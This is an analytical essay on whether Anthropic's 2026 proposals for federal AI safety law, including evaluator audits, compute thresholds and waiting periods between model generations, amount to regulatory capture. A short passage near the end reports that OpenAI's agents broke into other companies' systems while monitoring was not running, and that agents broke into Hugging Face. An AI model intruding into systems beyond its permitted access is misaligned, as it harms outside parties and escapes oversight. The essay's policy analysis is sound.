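Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The market for security products has a similar problem, but the buyer of an audit may prefer a poor one. Both bills would override some state laws on advanced AI, but under Anthropic's, only Congress, and not the Commerce Department, could have strengthened the standards later.

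Sacks had nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He made it in a 17 October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a stricter law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how quickly AI could help build its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind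 had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is rule-making that serves the regulated firms at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A firm's support for a rule does not prove capture, since a rule can benefit both the firm and the public. Better evidence comes from who drafted the rule, whose costs it raises, whether it blocks new competitors and whether the harm it targets is real. Firms can also capture regulation by weakening or preventing rules, so the same questions apply to opponents of regulation.

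Anthropic wrote the October draft and gave it to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies often draft bills, so the differences between the private text and Anthropic's public position are more telling. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had promised "surgical" limits on state law. The full framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), gave the licensing of evaluators as an example of what a federal law might cover. The October draft did not include licensing, and it would have stopped states from suspending dangerous models.

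Anthropic might want a judge involved for reasons other than profit, because the government had abruptly restricted two of the company's models in June and the Defense Department had already labelled it a risk. A court hearing would give small developers the same protection. This explains the demand for a hearing better than it explains letting evaluators certify themselves.

Amodei's plan would require other companies to accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already done voluntarily. Similarly, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law in California, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Such rules add little cost for the companies that wrote the practices and more for a newcomer. But the same difference in cost would arise if a careful company adopted a good practice and lawmakers then made it compulsory.

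The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equal one on 1 May. If each must wait 90 days before using its model to build the next, Anthropic can start on 1 April and the rival on 30 July. The wait delays Anthropic by three months and leaves its four-month lead unchanged. A leader could still benefit, because a rival could no longer overtake it by skipping the safety work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed it wants to influence.

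Sacks's complaint that the threshold blocks entrants has some force. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at the useful speed assumed earlier, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, not counting staff or failed attempts. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the price will probably fall. 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Lawmakers could meet most of the objection by adding a revenue test, as California did.

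Safety requirements that fall mainly on large companies can also help new ones. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan et al., 2024) models an established company that has to give up some performance to avoid damage to its reputation. A newcomer with fewer users attracts less attention from regulators and the public, so it can concentrate on performance and needs less data to compete.

A simplified example shows how much safety requirements could increase the data a newcomer needs to compete. Suppose a model's error is 10 divided by the square root of its number of data points, plus a penalty for meeting safety requirements. An established company with 1 million data points and a penalty of 0.04 has an error of 0.05. A newcomer with no penalty can match that with 40,000 data points. The newcomer would need about 111,000 if the law imposed half the company's penalty, and 1 million if it imposed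 the same penalty.

A high threshold therefore makes entry easier, and a uniform rule makes it harder. The model assumes that safety reduces performance and that customers choose on performance alone. But a bank choosing an agent to handle payments might well prefer the safer one, and the newcomer would then lose its advantage. Entry is also easier partly because the newcomer's product is less safe. Its customers may accept that risk, but its agents can also harm outsiders who had no say in the matter.

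OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and public bodies in Britain and Australia have documented other intrusions by agents. One known cause of the OpenAI break-ins was that the company's monitoring was not running on the test, which embedded evaluators could have noticed. The larger disasters are still forecasts, and Amodei's company sells protection against the ones he predicts.

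On this evidence, the October draft supports a charge of capture more clearly than the November plan does, but mostly in the parts that protected developers from enforcement. Sacks's version of the charge, that strict rules shut out competitors, depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion but cites no clause that would have this effect. Amodei's later proposals also count against the charge. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued.

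Sacks's alternative of leaving safety to the companies would not raise compliance costs or keep out new entrants, but the people harmed by agents would still bear the losses. This approach also has wealthy supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation and whose backers include the venture capital firm a16z, planned to spend $125 million during the year. Anthropic's $20 million went to an opposing group.

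A company can also influence the law by delaying it. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Klobuchar and Cruz described the bill's scope differently. According to Semafor, Klobuchar spoke of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems", while Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Cruz's description would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face.
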